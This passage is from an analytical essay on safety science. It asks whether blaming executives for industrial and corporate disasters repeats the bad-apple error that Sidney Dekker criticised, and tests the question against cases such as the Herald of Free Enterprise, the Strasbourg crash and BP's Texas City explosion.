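# Does blaming executives for disasters repeat the bad-apple error?

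## The bad-apple theory and how blame moved from operators to executives

The bad-apple theory is the belief that a complex system, such as an airline, a railway or a hospital, is basically safe and fails because of a few unreliable people. People who believe this respond to an accident by removing, retraining or punishing those people. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker described the theory and argued against it in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002). He mostly defends pilots, train drivers and doctors, but after large disasters, judges, prosecutors and newspapers have also blamed the managers and directors above them. If blaming the pilot is a mistake, blaming the chief executive may be the same mistake, or the chief executive's power over budgets, targets and staffing may make the case different.

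In an invented example, a tank explodes at a chemical plant after the operator on the night shift misses an alarm. One investigator writes that the operator missed the alarm. Another writes that the chief executive cut the budget, which reduced the night shift from two operators to one and left faulty sensors in place that set off the alarm several times a night. The budget explanation would also account for alarms that other operators missed on other nights, and it points to something the company can change. But like the first explanation, it attributes the explosion to one bad act by one person. It leaves out what the chief executive knew about the sensors, who was pressing for savings, and whether anyone else in the job would have refused to make the cut.

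### The old view and the new view

The idea Dekker defends is much older than his book. In 1947 Paul Fitts and a colleague named Jones published studies that looked for the causes of "pilot error" in the design of Second World War cockpits. Pilots kept confusing the flap handle with the landing gear handle because the two looked and felt the same and were in the same place. In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Dekker credits these studies with laying the groundwork for aviation human factors, the discipline that examines how equipment and working conditions shape what people do.

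Dekker calls this approach the new view. It treats human error as a symptom of trouble deeper in the system, so finding an error is the start of an inquiry. On the old view, error is the cause of the accident, and investigators can stop once they find it. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of the field, describes specialists' shift towards the new view as still under way.

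*The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* describes a VIP jet that pitched violently up and down during its descent, killing seven passengers who were not wearing seatbelts. Prosecutors charged the pilots, who appear careless if only two facts are considered. They had treated a warning light for the pitch control system as a false alarm, and they had left the seatbelt sign off at the top of the descent, contrary to the recommended procedure.

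Dekker then adds that the light had been on for four months, so the pilots had inherited the fault from the airline and from the organisation that maintained the aircraft. They had no checklist for it. Slowing to below 260 knots would have avoided the oscillations, but no manual included that instruction. As for the seatbelt sign, passengers on such jets hold meetings and work during the flight, and the person in the back is typically the pilots' employer. If the airline had dismissed the pilots and done nothing else, the next crew would have boarded the same aircraft with the same light and no procedure for it.

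This way of reading an accident rests on what Dekker calls the local rationality principle, which holds that people do what makes sense to them at the time, given their knowledge, their focus of attention, their own goals and their organisation's goals. He tells investigators to keep examining a puzzling action until it does make sense. The VIP jet case supports him well, because anyone could confirm the missing checklist and the old fault without taking the pilots' word for it. But he asks investigators to assume local rationality from the outset, so it is closer to a rule of method than to a finding, and it is hard to see which accident could refute it. The principle is also about how an action looked to the person who took it, and an action can make sense to someone who still should not have taken it.

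Dekker also divides any hazardous operation into a sharp end and a blunt end. People at the sharp end, such as pilots, drivers and surgeons, are in direct contact with the dangerous process. The blunt end consists of the organisations that supply them with equipment, training and colleagues, and also press them to be on time, save money and keep customers happy. Executives work at the blunt end, but Dekker includes only organisations there, such as airlines, hospitals, equipment vendors and regulators, and no individuals. The dispute is over whether investigators should ever place a named person there.

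### Four reactions to failure

In 2001 a US Navy submarine, surfacing fast to impress civilian visitors, struck a Japanese fishing vessel near Hawaii and killed nine people. The crew had been running late and had rushed the periscope check. Sixteen guests crowded the control room, and a key piece of sonar equipment was out of order. At a hearing, the commander's superior, an admiral, said he would like to punch him for not taking more time. Dekker uses the episode to introduce four features he finds in most reactions to failure.

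Reactions to failure are retrospective, because the person reacting already knows how events turned out. After a highly automated airliner crashed on a golf course short of a runway in India, the manufacturer remarked that the crew should have known they were in "open descent mode", in which the aircraft controls its speed by raising or lowering the nose. Outsiders identified the mode as the critical fact only after the crash.

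Bad-apple explanations are proximal, meaning they focus on the people closest to the accident in time and place. After two trains collided head-on at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, people first blamed the driver who had passed signal 109 at red. Many drivers had done the same in previous years, their union had complained that the signal was hard to see, and the trains had no automatic braking system because it had seemed too expensive.

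Bad-apple explanations are counterfactual, meaning that they list what people could have done to prevent the outcome. After an airliner crashed at Charlotte in 1994, US investigators wrote that it could have come through the windshear if the crew had held the nose at 15 degrees, set a particular thrust and raised the landing gear on schedule. That finding may help future crews, but it does not explain why this crew acted differently.

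They are also judgmental, because they give a verdict instead of an explanation. Medical writers use the phrase "misdiagnosis in spite of adequate data", which sounds like a reason for a patient's death but leaves out that the doctor's diagnosis fitted the data that seemed important at the time.

Hindsight bias contributes to all of this. Once people know an outcome, they tend to see it as more foreseeable than it was. Dekker compares an accident to a winding tunnel. An investigator outside can see every bend and where the tunnel ends, while the people inside could see only what was in front of them. He adds that observers assume a bad outcome came from an equally bad process, although sloppy work mostly ends well and careful work sometimes ends in disaster.

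Judging that someone is at fault easily leads to punishing them. In 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 crashed after take-off from Miami when oxygen generators in its cargo hold caught fire, and 110 people died. Employees of SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had loaded the generators without safety caps, and prosecutors charged them. An editor at the trade magazine *Aviation Week and Space Technology* approved, arguing that people who do their jobs badly should have some fear of prosecution. Dekker responds by pointing to the conditions in the hangar. The work card required mechanics to tell "expired" canisters from "expended" ones, though many were Spanish speakers reading English, and to fit caps that nobody had supplied. He argues that fear also makes matters worse, because people who expect punishment stop telling their bosses bad news.

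Many organisations try to deal with that problem through a just culture, a policy that sets out which errors they will learn from and which they will punish, so that staff keep reporting. Dekker goes further in the ValuJet argument. He holds that punishing and learning are mutually exclusive, whereas a just culture depends on combining them. He appeals to the balance of scientific opinion, and the strength of his case depends on how fear of punishment actually affects reporting.

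### How accident models drew attention upward

Investigators began to look at managers partly out of sympathy for pilots and partly because their models of how accidents happen changed. In the 1930s Heinrich pictured an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, only the first of which stood for conditions outside the person's control, according to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025). The psychologist James Reason later compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, the errors and violations of front-line workers. Others are latent conditions, which can exist in the organisation long before an accident, and *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* (2023) lists poor management decisions among them. In *Risk management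 in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) drew the system as a hierarchy that runs from legislators through managers and work planners down to operators. The engineer Nancy Leveson later analysed accidents as failures of control in a similar hierarchy.

In some fields, it is now routine to trace errors up to leadership. *Tackling medication errors* (2025), an article on patient safety, traces individual behaviour to organisational culture and culture to leadership. But according to the 2025 review of accident models, a model's assumptions shape the analysis, which in turn shapes the results. An investigator whose model includes poor management decisions will probably find some. Such findings, however common, are therefore weak evidence on their own that executives cause accidents. To show that they do in a given case, an investigator has to trace a particular decision to a particular condition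 at the sharp end.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

The best-known British example of blame moving up a company is the inquiry into the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. On 6 March 1987 this car ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured in and the ship capsized within minutes. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* gives the death toll as 193. The inquiry's 1987 report had confirmed 188 of those deaths.

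The assistant bosun, a junior member of the deck crew, told the inquiry that closing the doors was his job and that he had been asleep in his cabin. His testimony could have supported a bad-apple account. The Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'* reports that Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, also found the management of the ferry company, Townsend Thoresen, at fault, and wrote that "the disease of sloppiness" had affected the company from top to bottom. Sheen extended the blame to the boardroom while finding that the captain, the first officer and the assistant bosun shared responsibility. His phrase describes the whole company rather than one crew member, but by Dekker's standard "sloppiness" is still a judgment, and it leaves open why the managers worked as they did.

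In a later British inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, Charles Haddon-Cave criticised the defence company BAE Systems for failing to build a culture committed to safety. He wrote that responsibility "must lie with the leadership of the company".

In the ferry case, prosecutors followed the inquiry up the company's hierarchy, but the prosecution failed. The Director of Public Prosecutions initially decided against charges. After an inquest returned a verdict of unlawful killing, he ordered a police investigation, and in 1989 he summoned seven people, from the assistant bosun up to director level, along with the company itself, by then called P&O European Ferries. The company argued unsuccessfully that a corporation could not commit manslaughter because it was not a natural person. The trial opened in 1990 and collapsed after 27 days. The prosecution had to show an "obvious"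 risk that the ferry would sail with its doors open and capsize. The Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* quotes the judge, Sir Michael Turner, rejecting this claim: "It was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them." He told the jury that there was too little evidence to convict the company or five of the seven defendants, and the state dropped the charges against the other two. The captain's lawyer said that his client had relied on procedures that had proved safe on 60,000 crossings.

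Turner's objection was in effect about hindsight, and he applied it to both senior officials and seamen. It did not refute Sheen. The two judges reached different results because they were doing different things, and the word "blame" covers both of those things and a third.

Explaining an event means showing how it came about, and an explanation can name a dozen contributors without finding any of them guilty. Making someone answer for an event means requiring them to account for their decisions to people entitled to ask, whether or not any sanction follows. The assistant bosun did this when he told the inquiry where he had been. Punishing someone means imposing a loss on them for what they did. It is the most demanding of the three because it requires proof that this person did wrong by a standard that applied at the time. Sheen could explain the capsize by the state of the company's management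 without showing that any one director had foreseen it, but Turner needed that proof because he had to decide on punishment. Dekker's arguments count strongly against an explanation that stops at one person and against punishment that frightens people into silence, but they give much less reason to excuse a director from answering for a decision.

Critics of blaming executives argue that it applies the old view to people in more senior jobs. Dekker warns against settling for human error "by any other human" as an explanation, and against shifting blame "higher". The critics argue that executives, like operators, act on partial knowledge under competing pressures. If a company replaces its chief executive but leaves those pressures in place, the successor is likely to make much the same decisions.

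Those who defend naming executives answer that executives set the budgets, staffing and targets that everyone else works under, so an account that omits executives leaves out part of the cause. An executive usually has more authority than an operator, more time to decide and more chances to ask how a decision will affect safety. On this view, executives owe an explanation that operators do not, even where no court would convict them.

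## The objection: blaming an executive repeats the same errors

The case against blaming executives is a reconstruction that draws mostly on Dekker's ideas. He wrote about supervisors, managers and regulators, and he wanted investigators to keep asking questions when they reached one of them. Critics of blaming executives go further and conclude that naming a chief executive explains a disaster no better than naming a pilot does.

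### What Dekker wrote about managers and regulators

Dekker's most direct remarks are in the paper on Fitts and Jones, where he criticises the systems investigators use to classify errors in an accident. With one of these, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, investigators look beyond the pilot to the supervisors and the organisation. Its "unsafe supervision" category includes failures to provide guidance, oversight or training, and too little opportunity for crews to rest. Dekker objects that these entries record what supervisors failed to do but not why. He writes that replacing operator failure with supervisory or organisational failure "is meaningless and explains nothing".

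Shappell and Wiegmann, who described the scheme in 2001, observe that after a fatal crash a pilot's colleagues and supervisors often tell investigators that they "knew it would happen to him some day". An investigator who follows the scheme then blames the supervisors for not stopping him. Dekker replies that people who know an outcome easily put together a history that leads up to it. The same supervisors may have had doubts about several pilots who never crashed, but nobody interviews them about those pilots. Dekker sees such findings as examples of the fundamental attribution error, psychologists' term for explaining what people do by their character while overlooking their circumstances. In his view, investigators who use the scheme still make this error, only about someone more senior.

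*The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* lists "managerial deficiencies" and "regulatory shortfalls" alongside "loss of situation awareness", a phrase investigators use when a pilot has missed something important. Investigators who hold the old view accept any of these labels as a conclusion. The last chapter tells investigators not to settle on someone else as the culprit, "whoever they are or wherever they are". That wording could cover executives, but in context it is an instruction to keep going, because replacing operator error with organisational error only brings investigators to the start of another investigation. A report can therefore include a manager's decision, as long as the investigator also finds out why the manager made it.

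Dekker himself treats regulators this way. After an accident, investigators can always find something that the regulator failed to check, and he considers that finding close to worthless. Inspectors have heavy workloads and must keep up with changing technology, and their narrow technical training seldom prepares them to foresee the complicated sequences that produce accidents. He advises investigators to find out why the inspectors' priorities made sense to them, just as they would with a pilot.

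Dekker treats a group of managers in much the same way. In an organisation he does not name, new operators break procedures as an initiation rite when they qualify on a new machine, and managers demote the ones they catch. Someone proposed making a few of the worst offenders into teachers, who could tell new operators about the pressure from their own experience. The managers voted against this because all the operators expected punishment, and a teaching post would have looked like approval. Dekker thinks the demotions entrenched the rite, since operators learned mainly not to get caught, but he does not call the managers negligent. He gives their reasons and adds that they had very likely broken procedures themselves as new operators, which made it hard for them to campaign against the rite.

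Dekker does not want investigators to avoid senior levels either. He argues that changing how a company allocates money and staff is hard but achieves more than retraining or demoting an operator, which is easy and achieves little. After a DC-10 airliner hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, the accident report named the captain's decision to continue at low level when the crew was unsure of its position as the probable cause. A later commission of inquiry found that the dominant cause was a mistake by airline officials who programmed the aircraft's computers, and it attributed that mistake more to the airline's procedures than to the officials. After an Air Ontario crash at Dryden, Canada, in 1989, where the captain had taken off with ice and snow on the wings, Judge Moshansky declined to name a probable cause. His commission made 191 recommendations, including some on the selection and turnover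 of managers and on corporate takeovers in the airline industry. As Dekker tells it, both inquiries extended to the upper levels of a company without treating one manager as the explanation.

Dekker also notes that recommendations of this kind concern people so far from daily operations that they can easily deny responsibility for the accident or for preventing the next one. He sees a risk that senior people will escape attention, and also that investigators will simply condemn them.

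In *Drift into Failure* (2011), Dekker turned to the slow decline of whole organisations. According to GovLoop's *How Organizations Fail (Part Two)*, a blog post summarising the book, he criticises the search for a "bad actor" who broke some part of the system, and argues that people at Enron and BP made decisions that were rational given what they knew locally. Workers on the BP rig settled for "good enough" to meet tight deadlines, and each shortcut looked minor. The blogger also complains that experts in the news blamed executives, brokers and buyers, but that complaint is in the blogger's own words, so it is weaker evidence of Dekker's opinion than his two earlier texts.

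### From operators to executives

The critics' argument can be set out in three steps:

1. An explanation that ends with one person's error is a poor one. The accident had other necessary causes, the action made sense to that person at the time, hindsight makes the error look more obvious than it was, and a replacement would work under the same conditions.
2. None of these reasons depends on the person's rank.
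3. An explanation that ends with an executive's error is therefore a poor one too.

Dekker argues at length for the reasons in the first step. The critics infer that these reasons apply at every rank, and Dekker would probably agree, since he writes "whoever they are or wherever they are". The inference is weak because a reason that doesn't mention rank can still depend on facts that differ between ranks. Each reason therefore needs checking against what executives actually do.

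The point about other necessary causes carries over best to executives. Dekker compares two official accounts of an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The Colombian aviation authority, which employed the air traffic controller, cleared the controller and blamed the pilots for using the cockpit automation badly. The airline blamed the controller's language and inattention, the lack of radar coverage and a faulty navigation database. Dekker thinks both listed real factors but were wrong to leave out the rest. He writes that what people call the root cause is simply the place where they stop looking. *The complexity of failure*, by Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, finds single-factor explanations in medicine, military operations and road traffic as well as aviation, and lists "who was to blame?" among the questions that perpetuate them. *Balancing Accountability and Learning*,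 a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, similarly attributes accidents to the system rather than its component parts.

In the invented chemical plant, the explosion would not have happened without the faulty sensors, the missed alarm, the single-operator shift and the executive's budget cut. A report that names only the budget cut leaves out three necessary causes, so the objection is right that the executive isn't the whole explanation. But the budget cut was necessary too, so the objection doesn't justify leaving the executive out.

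Some critics would add that the causes do not stop at the chief executive. Directors set the executive's targets, investors press the directors, and other people press the investors. If an investigator moves from the operator to the executive because the executive shaped the operator's work, the same reason seems to require moving on again. The evidence alone cannot determine where to stop, but some stopping points are still more useful than others. Dekker himself ranks changes to budgets and staffing above retraining one operator. An investigator can reasonably stop at a decision that a company can change.

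Whether an executive's decision made sense at the time depends largely on what the executive knew. Dekker describes a safety culture as one that allows the boss to hear bad news. He says the easier problem is getting reports to the boss, which many organisations try to do with reporting systems, and the harder one is deciding what counts as bad news. If everyone in an airline regards punctual departures as normal, nobody reports that crews hurry their checks to achieve them, and the chief executive sees only good punctuality figures. An executive in that position has a real defence, but it rests on facts about the particular company. In the VIP jet case, the missing checklist supported the pilots' defence, and an executive's defence needs comparable evidence, such as proof that the reports stopped two levels below.

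Hindsight affects judgments of senior people as much as judgments of pilots, but it can matter less when someone had warned of the danger beforehand. Dekker describes a Boeing 747 that crashed during a typhoon when its crew tried to take off from a runway that was under construction but still had the markings and lights of a working one. Pilots had complained about the runway for years, and said that the airport authorities were "setting a trap for a dark and stormy night". The head of the country's aviation administration still blamed human error. Critics could fault the airport authorities for leaving the markings in place without relying on hindsight, because the pilots had already said they were dangerous. An investigator would still have to find out which officials received the complaints, and how many other complaints they had to deal with.

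The claim that a replacement would do the same is the hardest to transfer from pilots to executives. For pilots, Dekker can often support it by counting similar errors. Fitts examined 460 cases of "pilot error" and found the same confusions of handles repeatedly. Before an airliner flew into a mountain near Strasbourg in eastern France, crews at several other airlines had made the same mistake as its crew. The Strasbourg crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in a different mode that used the same knob, and it took the setting as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. When many crews make the same mistake, the cockpit is a better explanation than anything particular to one crew. A company has only one chief executive at a time, and that person may cut a particular budget only once, so investigators seldom have a comparable series. They would have to look at other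 companies, whose circumstances differ. The critics may be right that a successor would have made the same cut, but the studies of pilots do not establish it.

### The warning system at Strasbourg

The Strasbourg crash also involved a company-level decision, so we can use it to check how far Dekker's four reactions to failure apply to an executive. The airline had chosen not to install ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft gets too close to the terrain. These systems gave many false alarms at the time, especially over mountains, where the airline flew many short routes. Dekker does not say who made the decision, but suppose it was the chief executive.

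The reaction relies on hindsight, because everyone notices the missing alarm after the crash. When the airline's managers made their choice, the alarm often went off for no reason. They could reasonably have worried that crews would learn to ignore it, as the VIP jet's pilots had learned to ignore their warning light.

It is just as easy to write a counterfactual finding, such as that the crew might have pulled up in time if the airline had fitted the system. This may well be correct, because one of the crews that had earlier confused the two modes avoided disaster when their own system sounded. That is a good reason to install the system on other aircraft, but it does not explain why this airline had decided against it.

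A judgmental finding might be that management failed to equip its aircraft properly, or that it put savings before safety. Either would judge the airline's decision instead of giving the reason for it. The second would also invent a motive, because Dekker mentions false alarms but not cost. He does report that automatic braking had seemed too expensive at Ladbroke Grove, but an investigator who concluded that managers were saving money in both cases would be wrong about the airline.

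Only the proximal reaction, focusing on whoever was nearest, does not apply to blaming an executive. The chief executive was nowhere near the mountain and had made the decision well before the flight. To find that decision, an investigator has to look past the people closest to the crash, as Dekker asks investigators to do. People who blame an executive may be making a different mistake, which is to pick the best-known person. Looking beyond the cockpit to the company corrects the first mistake, but correcting this one requires looking at less prominent people, such as the engineers who assessed the warning system and the directors who accepted their advice.

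How much hindsight distorts a finding about an executive depends on the records. Dekker believes investigators can reconstruct past situations objectively to a great extent, and large companies keep minutes, budget papers and correspondence. If the airline's files contained a letter from its senior pilots asking for the warning system and a refusal from the chief executive, an investigator could assess the refusal by what the pilots wrote, without using the crash as evidence.

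Dekker warns that investigators can also misread the files. They may confuse information that was available with information that someone noticed. A letter in the archive may have reached the chief executive as one line in a long summary. Investigators may also cherry-pick, choosing a theme and collecting fragments that fit it. Ten emails about cost, written over several years for unrelated reasons, can look like one consistent attitude when printed together. Dekker's remedy is to put each piece back into the situation it came from. He recommends the interview questions of the researcher Gary Klein, who asks people which goals governed their actions, whether those goals conflicted, and whether they were short of time. Klein interviewed firefighters, pilots and nurses, but his questions would suit a chief executive equally well.

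### "Failure of leadership" as an explanation

Official and academic critics of companies often use broader language. A US commission investigated the Gulf of Mexico oil spill that followed the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The Belfer Center's *How BP Commission Dropped Ball* faults the commission for not looking at BP's wider leadership and organisational failures. It argues that assessing them would have exposed a "failure of leadership" and pushed the whole industry to make boards and senior managers accountable for safety.

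Dekker has two tests for phrases of this kind, which he applies to labels such as "complacency". The investigator should be able to say exactly which actions the label refers to and how they contributed to the outcome. Once the investigator has stated both, the label is unnecessary. He illustrates this with an airliner that struck a seawall short of the runway at Boston's Logan airport in 1973, killing all 89 people on board. The safety board reported that the first officer had concentrated on a slightly faulty instrument, which showed him where to steer, and had paid too little attention to his altitude, heading and airspeed. Dekker expects that a modern report would blame complacency or a loss of situation awareness. Readers would learn less from such a report and find it harder to prove wrong.

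"Failure of leadership" does badly on both tests. A finding about BP that passed them would identify a decision, the people who made it, the information they had, and how it changed the work on the rig. The Belfer Center's critique asks for part of this. It asks whether the company had clear responsibility at senior level for deepwater drilling, and whether its culture prevented people from cutting corners to save time or money. An investigator following Dekker would want the same information. The objection therefore applies to the label, but not to the request for an investigation of senior management. The critique is less persuasive where it assumes that the investigation would have found a failure of leadership.

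### Theranos, Purdue Pharma, Enron and Wirecard

Peter Stephenson, Richard Bolden and Morgen Witzel make a similar objection about company scandals in "The Dark Pyramid", an article in the *British Journal of Management*. They studied the blood-testing start-up Theranos, the drug maker Purdue Pharma, the energy trader Enron and the payments firm Wirecard. According to the University of Exeter's *‘Making villains’ ignores wider truth behind corporate scandals*, they analysed all available media reports and academic literature on the four cases. The "pyramid" is a framework for examining how conditions inside a company, outside pressures and failures of regulation combine to produce harm.

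The researchers found contributors of all three kinds in every case. Enron and Wirecard paid their own auditors. An independent analyst testified after Enron's bankruptcy that financial analysts had all the information they needed to challenge the company's figures, but their employers were competing for Enron's business. The German regulator BaFin gave Wirecard a good deal of protection. At Theranos, investors rewarded the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, for overconfidence. Journalists first presented her as a visionary and later told the company's collapse as a story about her. Stephenson concludes that vilifying individuals does not help anyone understand such scandals or prevent the next one.

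These details support the claim that a story about one leader leaves a lot out, but they are weaker evidence about how much the leader mattered. The researchers chose four companies that had collapsed in scandal. Many other companies also paid their own auditors and worked under the same regulators, and most of them did not end like Enron. To separate the effect of the surroundings from the effect of the leaders, someone would have to compare the four with companies that faced similar pressures and stayed honest. Another difficulty is that much of the researchers' material came from media reports, although they criticise journalists for turning complicated failures into personal stories.

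Stephenson also says that the harm would not have been possible without the wider network of internal, external and regulatory factors. That may be true, but it could also be true that the harm would not have been possible without the people in charge. If an accident or a fraud needs several contributors, finding more of them does not rule out those already found. He appears to accept this, since he describes leaders as playing a part "alongside a host of other individuals".

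His comparison of Holmes with Steve Jobs illustrates outcome bias well. He suggests that both exaggerated, promised too much and hoped to catch up, and that people celebrate Jobs because Apple overcame its problems. Anyone who condemns Holmes only because Theranos failed is judging the process by the result. But the two products carried different risks. Patients and doctors act on blood test results, so promising too much about a test can expose people to harm from the first day of use, whether or not the company eventually succeeds.

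The researchers criticize regulators more harshly than Dekker would. They argue that regulators "actively enabled the process" in each case, and they stress that the US Food and Drug Administration is legally responsible for ensuring that the drugs it approves are safe. By the standard of Dekker's *Field Guide*, the regulators' failure still needs explaining. The *Field Guide* also dismisses complaints that regulators collude with companies as largely a red herring. Dekker seems to have changed his view since then, because GovLoop reports that *Drift into Failure* includes the capture of protective bodies among the features of drift, with BP's regulator as the example.

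The objection is hard to apply to fraud. Dekker developed his argument for people who were trying to do their jobs and did not want an accident. In the *Field Guide* he sends investigators who find deliberate sabotage to criminology, because human factors methods are of little use there. Fraud belongs in the same category because it is also deliberate. False accounts may make sense to the person who writes them, given that person's goals, but that does not make the deception more excusable. Enron and Wirecard are therefore poor tests of whether critics judge honest executives too harshly. The Strasbourg airline is a better test, because its managers had a reason they could have stated openly.

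### Accountability in the systems approach

In the last chapter of the *Field Guide*, Dekker acknowledges that managers, supervisors and board members who have to explain a failure to customers, shareholders and lawyers may see his method as a ploy to excuse defective operators. He answers that he is explaining what people did. He says that whether to excuse them depends on the norms and laws of the organisation or profession, and he leaves that question aside. An executive who cites his work to avoid giving any account of a decision is therefore using it to settle a question that Dekker did not try to settle.

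The same accusation came up in a dispute about hospitals. Philip Levitt, a retired neurosurgeon, wrote in a newspaper article that the medical profession had put its faith in a systems approach that did not address the problem of harm to patients. In *The systems approach to medicine*, Dekker and Leveson replied that some critics like him mistook the approach for more checklists and rules, while others thought it meant blaming the system so that no individual has to answer. They wrote that a systems approach "does not eschew individual responsibility and accountability". Levitt did not accept this, and in *Challenging the systems approach* he took up why rates of harm in hospitals were not improving. Dekker and Leveson (2014) answered him in *The bad apple theory won't work*.

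Dekker and Leveson observe that doctors and nurses often suffer so badly after harming a patient that the profession calls them "second victims", which suggests that they already hold themselves accountable. More importantly for executives, Dekker and Leveson think that every part of a system has its own responsibilities. Surgeons are responsible for operating safely, and other people for making sure that the surgeons have what they need.

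Dekker and Leveson also accept that some people are not good enough at their jobs. Airlines select, train and repeatedly check pilots, and have procedures for those who fall short, rather than relying on pilots to notice that their own skills have declined. Dekker and Leveson recommend something similar for medicine. They do not discuss chief executives, but their reasoning extends easily to them. A company that takes competence seriously would not let its chief executive be the only judge of whether they understand the company's hazards.

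Their main example is a surgeon in New Zealand whom prosecutors charged over the deaths of several patients. He had been operating with medical students as assistants because no competent help was available. Dekker and Leveson argue that prosecuting him solved nothing, since he had little control over these conditions and most surgeons would have struggled in them. Their defense rests on a shortage of staff, and under their own division of responsibilities, providing staff was someone else's job, though they do not say whose. To find out, an investigator would have to ask who allowed operations to continue without qualified assistants, what that person knew about the risk to patients, and whether they had the authority and money to do anything else.

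## The reply: how executive decisions shape the conditions of work

People who defend naming executives start from cases like the New Zealand surgeon's, in which someone else was responsible for providing staff. Their argument works only if investigators can trace a decision about staffing, maintenance or bonuses from head office to the place where people got hurt.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180, is unusually well documented. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigated it, interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Contrary to the start-up procedure, workers restarting a unit that boosts the octane of petrol left a drain valve closed for over three hours while liquid flowed into a distillation tower. The tower overflowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel whose stack opened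 straight to the air. About 7,600 gallons of flammable liquid shot out of the stack in under two minutes, and a pickup truck idling nearby ignited the vapour. All the dead were in or near work trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

The operator's display showed less than nine feet of liquid in the tower, and falling, while the real level was rising toward 158 feet. One of the high-level alarms had failed. The operator believed he had instructions not to send liquid to the storage tanks, and he and his colleagues had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. An investigator who stopped at the drain valve would have missed all this and written a bad-apple account. The agency's investigators accepted, as Dekker would have, that people in the control room had done what made sense to them, and then asked how the refinery had got into that condition.

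### Rasmussen's boundaries and Leveson's control structure

In a 1997 paper, Rasmussen modelled how a workplace gets into such a condition without anyone choosing it. He pictures work inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the company fails financially, beyond another the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers push the work away from financial failure by demanding savings, which he calls a cost gradient. Workers look for easier ways of doing the job, which he calls an effort gradient. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which he compares to the random movements of gas molecules. Both pressures favour variations that save money or effort, so the work drifts towards the safety boundary.

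People seldom notice the drift, because a hazardous plant has several layers of defence, and if someone weakens one, the others still hold. How close a worker is to an accident therefore depends on what other people have done to the other layers, which the worker usually can't see. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators had run the tower above the range of its level gauge in over three-quarters of the start-ups in the previous five years. They did so because a high level protected a furnace connected to the tower. Nothing exploded, operators did not report the deviations, and managers did not look for them in the computer records.

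Rasmussen himself uses the capsize of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* as an example. He traces it to separate decisions about the ship's design, passenger numbers, cargo, timetables and berths. Each department was trying to save money within its own area, and none could see how its savings combined with the others'.

The model supports the defenders' case because Rasmussen expects management to supply the cost gradient. But he also argues that if someone had prevented the immediate cause of such an accident, another cause would probably have triggered it later, which supports the critics' point about replacing a chief executive while the pressure stays. Rasmussen supports the model with accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, but nobody can measure how far a plant is from the boundary until it has crossed it. Almost any accident at a company that was saving money will therefore seem to fit,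 which weakens the model as support for either side.

Nancy Leveson's control structure makes the idea easier to check in a particular company. Each level of an organisation places constraints on the level below and needs feedback on whether those constraints are holding. For example, a head office that required two people in a control room during every start-up would also need to check that two people were there. An accident can follow if nobody set the constraint, if people lower down could not meet it, or if the feedback was wrong. Rasmussen likewise writes that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Investigators can therefore examine both what an executive required and what feedback the executive arranged to get.

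### Four kinds of decision at Texas City

Executives affect hazards through budgets, staffing and schedules, incentives, and the statements they make or approve about acceptable risk. These influences differ in how quickly they take effect and how easily an investigator can prove the connection.

BP acquired the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco. In 1999 BP's group chief executive, whom EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* identifies as John Browne, set a target of cutting business units' cash costs by at least 25 percent from 1998 levels by 2001. The head of BP's refining and marketing division told refinery executives that the target was more of a directive than a loose goal. Texas City's fixed cash costs fell by about 23 percent within a year. Managers there cut maintenance, inspection staff, training courses, fire drills and safety committee meetings. They also cut capital spending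 on safe operation and legal compliance by 45 percent, or $33 million.

A budget cut of this kind can take years to cause harm, because equipment wears out gradually. The best evidence of a link would be a request for a particular repair, a refusal that mentioned money, and the later failure of the same part. The evidence about the blowdown drum at Texas City comes close to this. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that cost had discouraged refinery officials from replacing the drum with a flare system, which burns off escaping vapour. A flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

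Staffing decisions take effect faster, since a new roster changes the work from the next shift. After the 1999 cut, the refinery went from two control board operators in that area to one. In 2003 it gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. A BP hazard review the same year recommended a second operator during start-ups, but the refinery never provided one. An investigator can prove all of this from rosters, but showing that it mattered would also require evidence of how a second person would have changed what happened in the control room.

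Schedules can affect safety within days. In March 2004 a pipe ruptured at another Texas City unit and caused a $30 million fire. Workers had found thinning pipe near the end of a maintenance shutdown, but nobody repaired it before the unit restarted. BP's own investigators described "intimidation to meet schedule and budget" when the discovery conflicted with the restart date.

The Texas City refinery's bonus plan needed approval from refining executives in London. Cost accounted for half of the bonus and safety for a tenth. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which left out deaths and process safety, the engineering term for preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. Staff can respond to a new bonus formula within a year or so, so the best evidence that bonuses affect their work is a change in behaviour soon after the formula changes. The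 share of process safety tasks that staff completed fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the manager responsible said it had been falling since 2003, when it stopped counting towards the bonus. This suggests that the formula affected their work, but budgets were tight in the same years, and this was only one refinery.

Stated risk tolerance is harder to document, because companies rarely write down that they accept a danger. Texas City's managers came close to doing so in a strategy they presented to the head of refining and marketing in July 2004. They proposed to rely where possible on people and procedures instead of new hardware. They wrote that this would save capital but require staff to "operate within the shrinking margin for human error". They wanted to compensate with better training and closer attention to rules.

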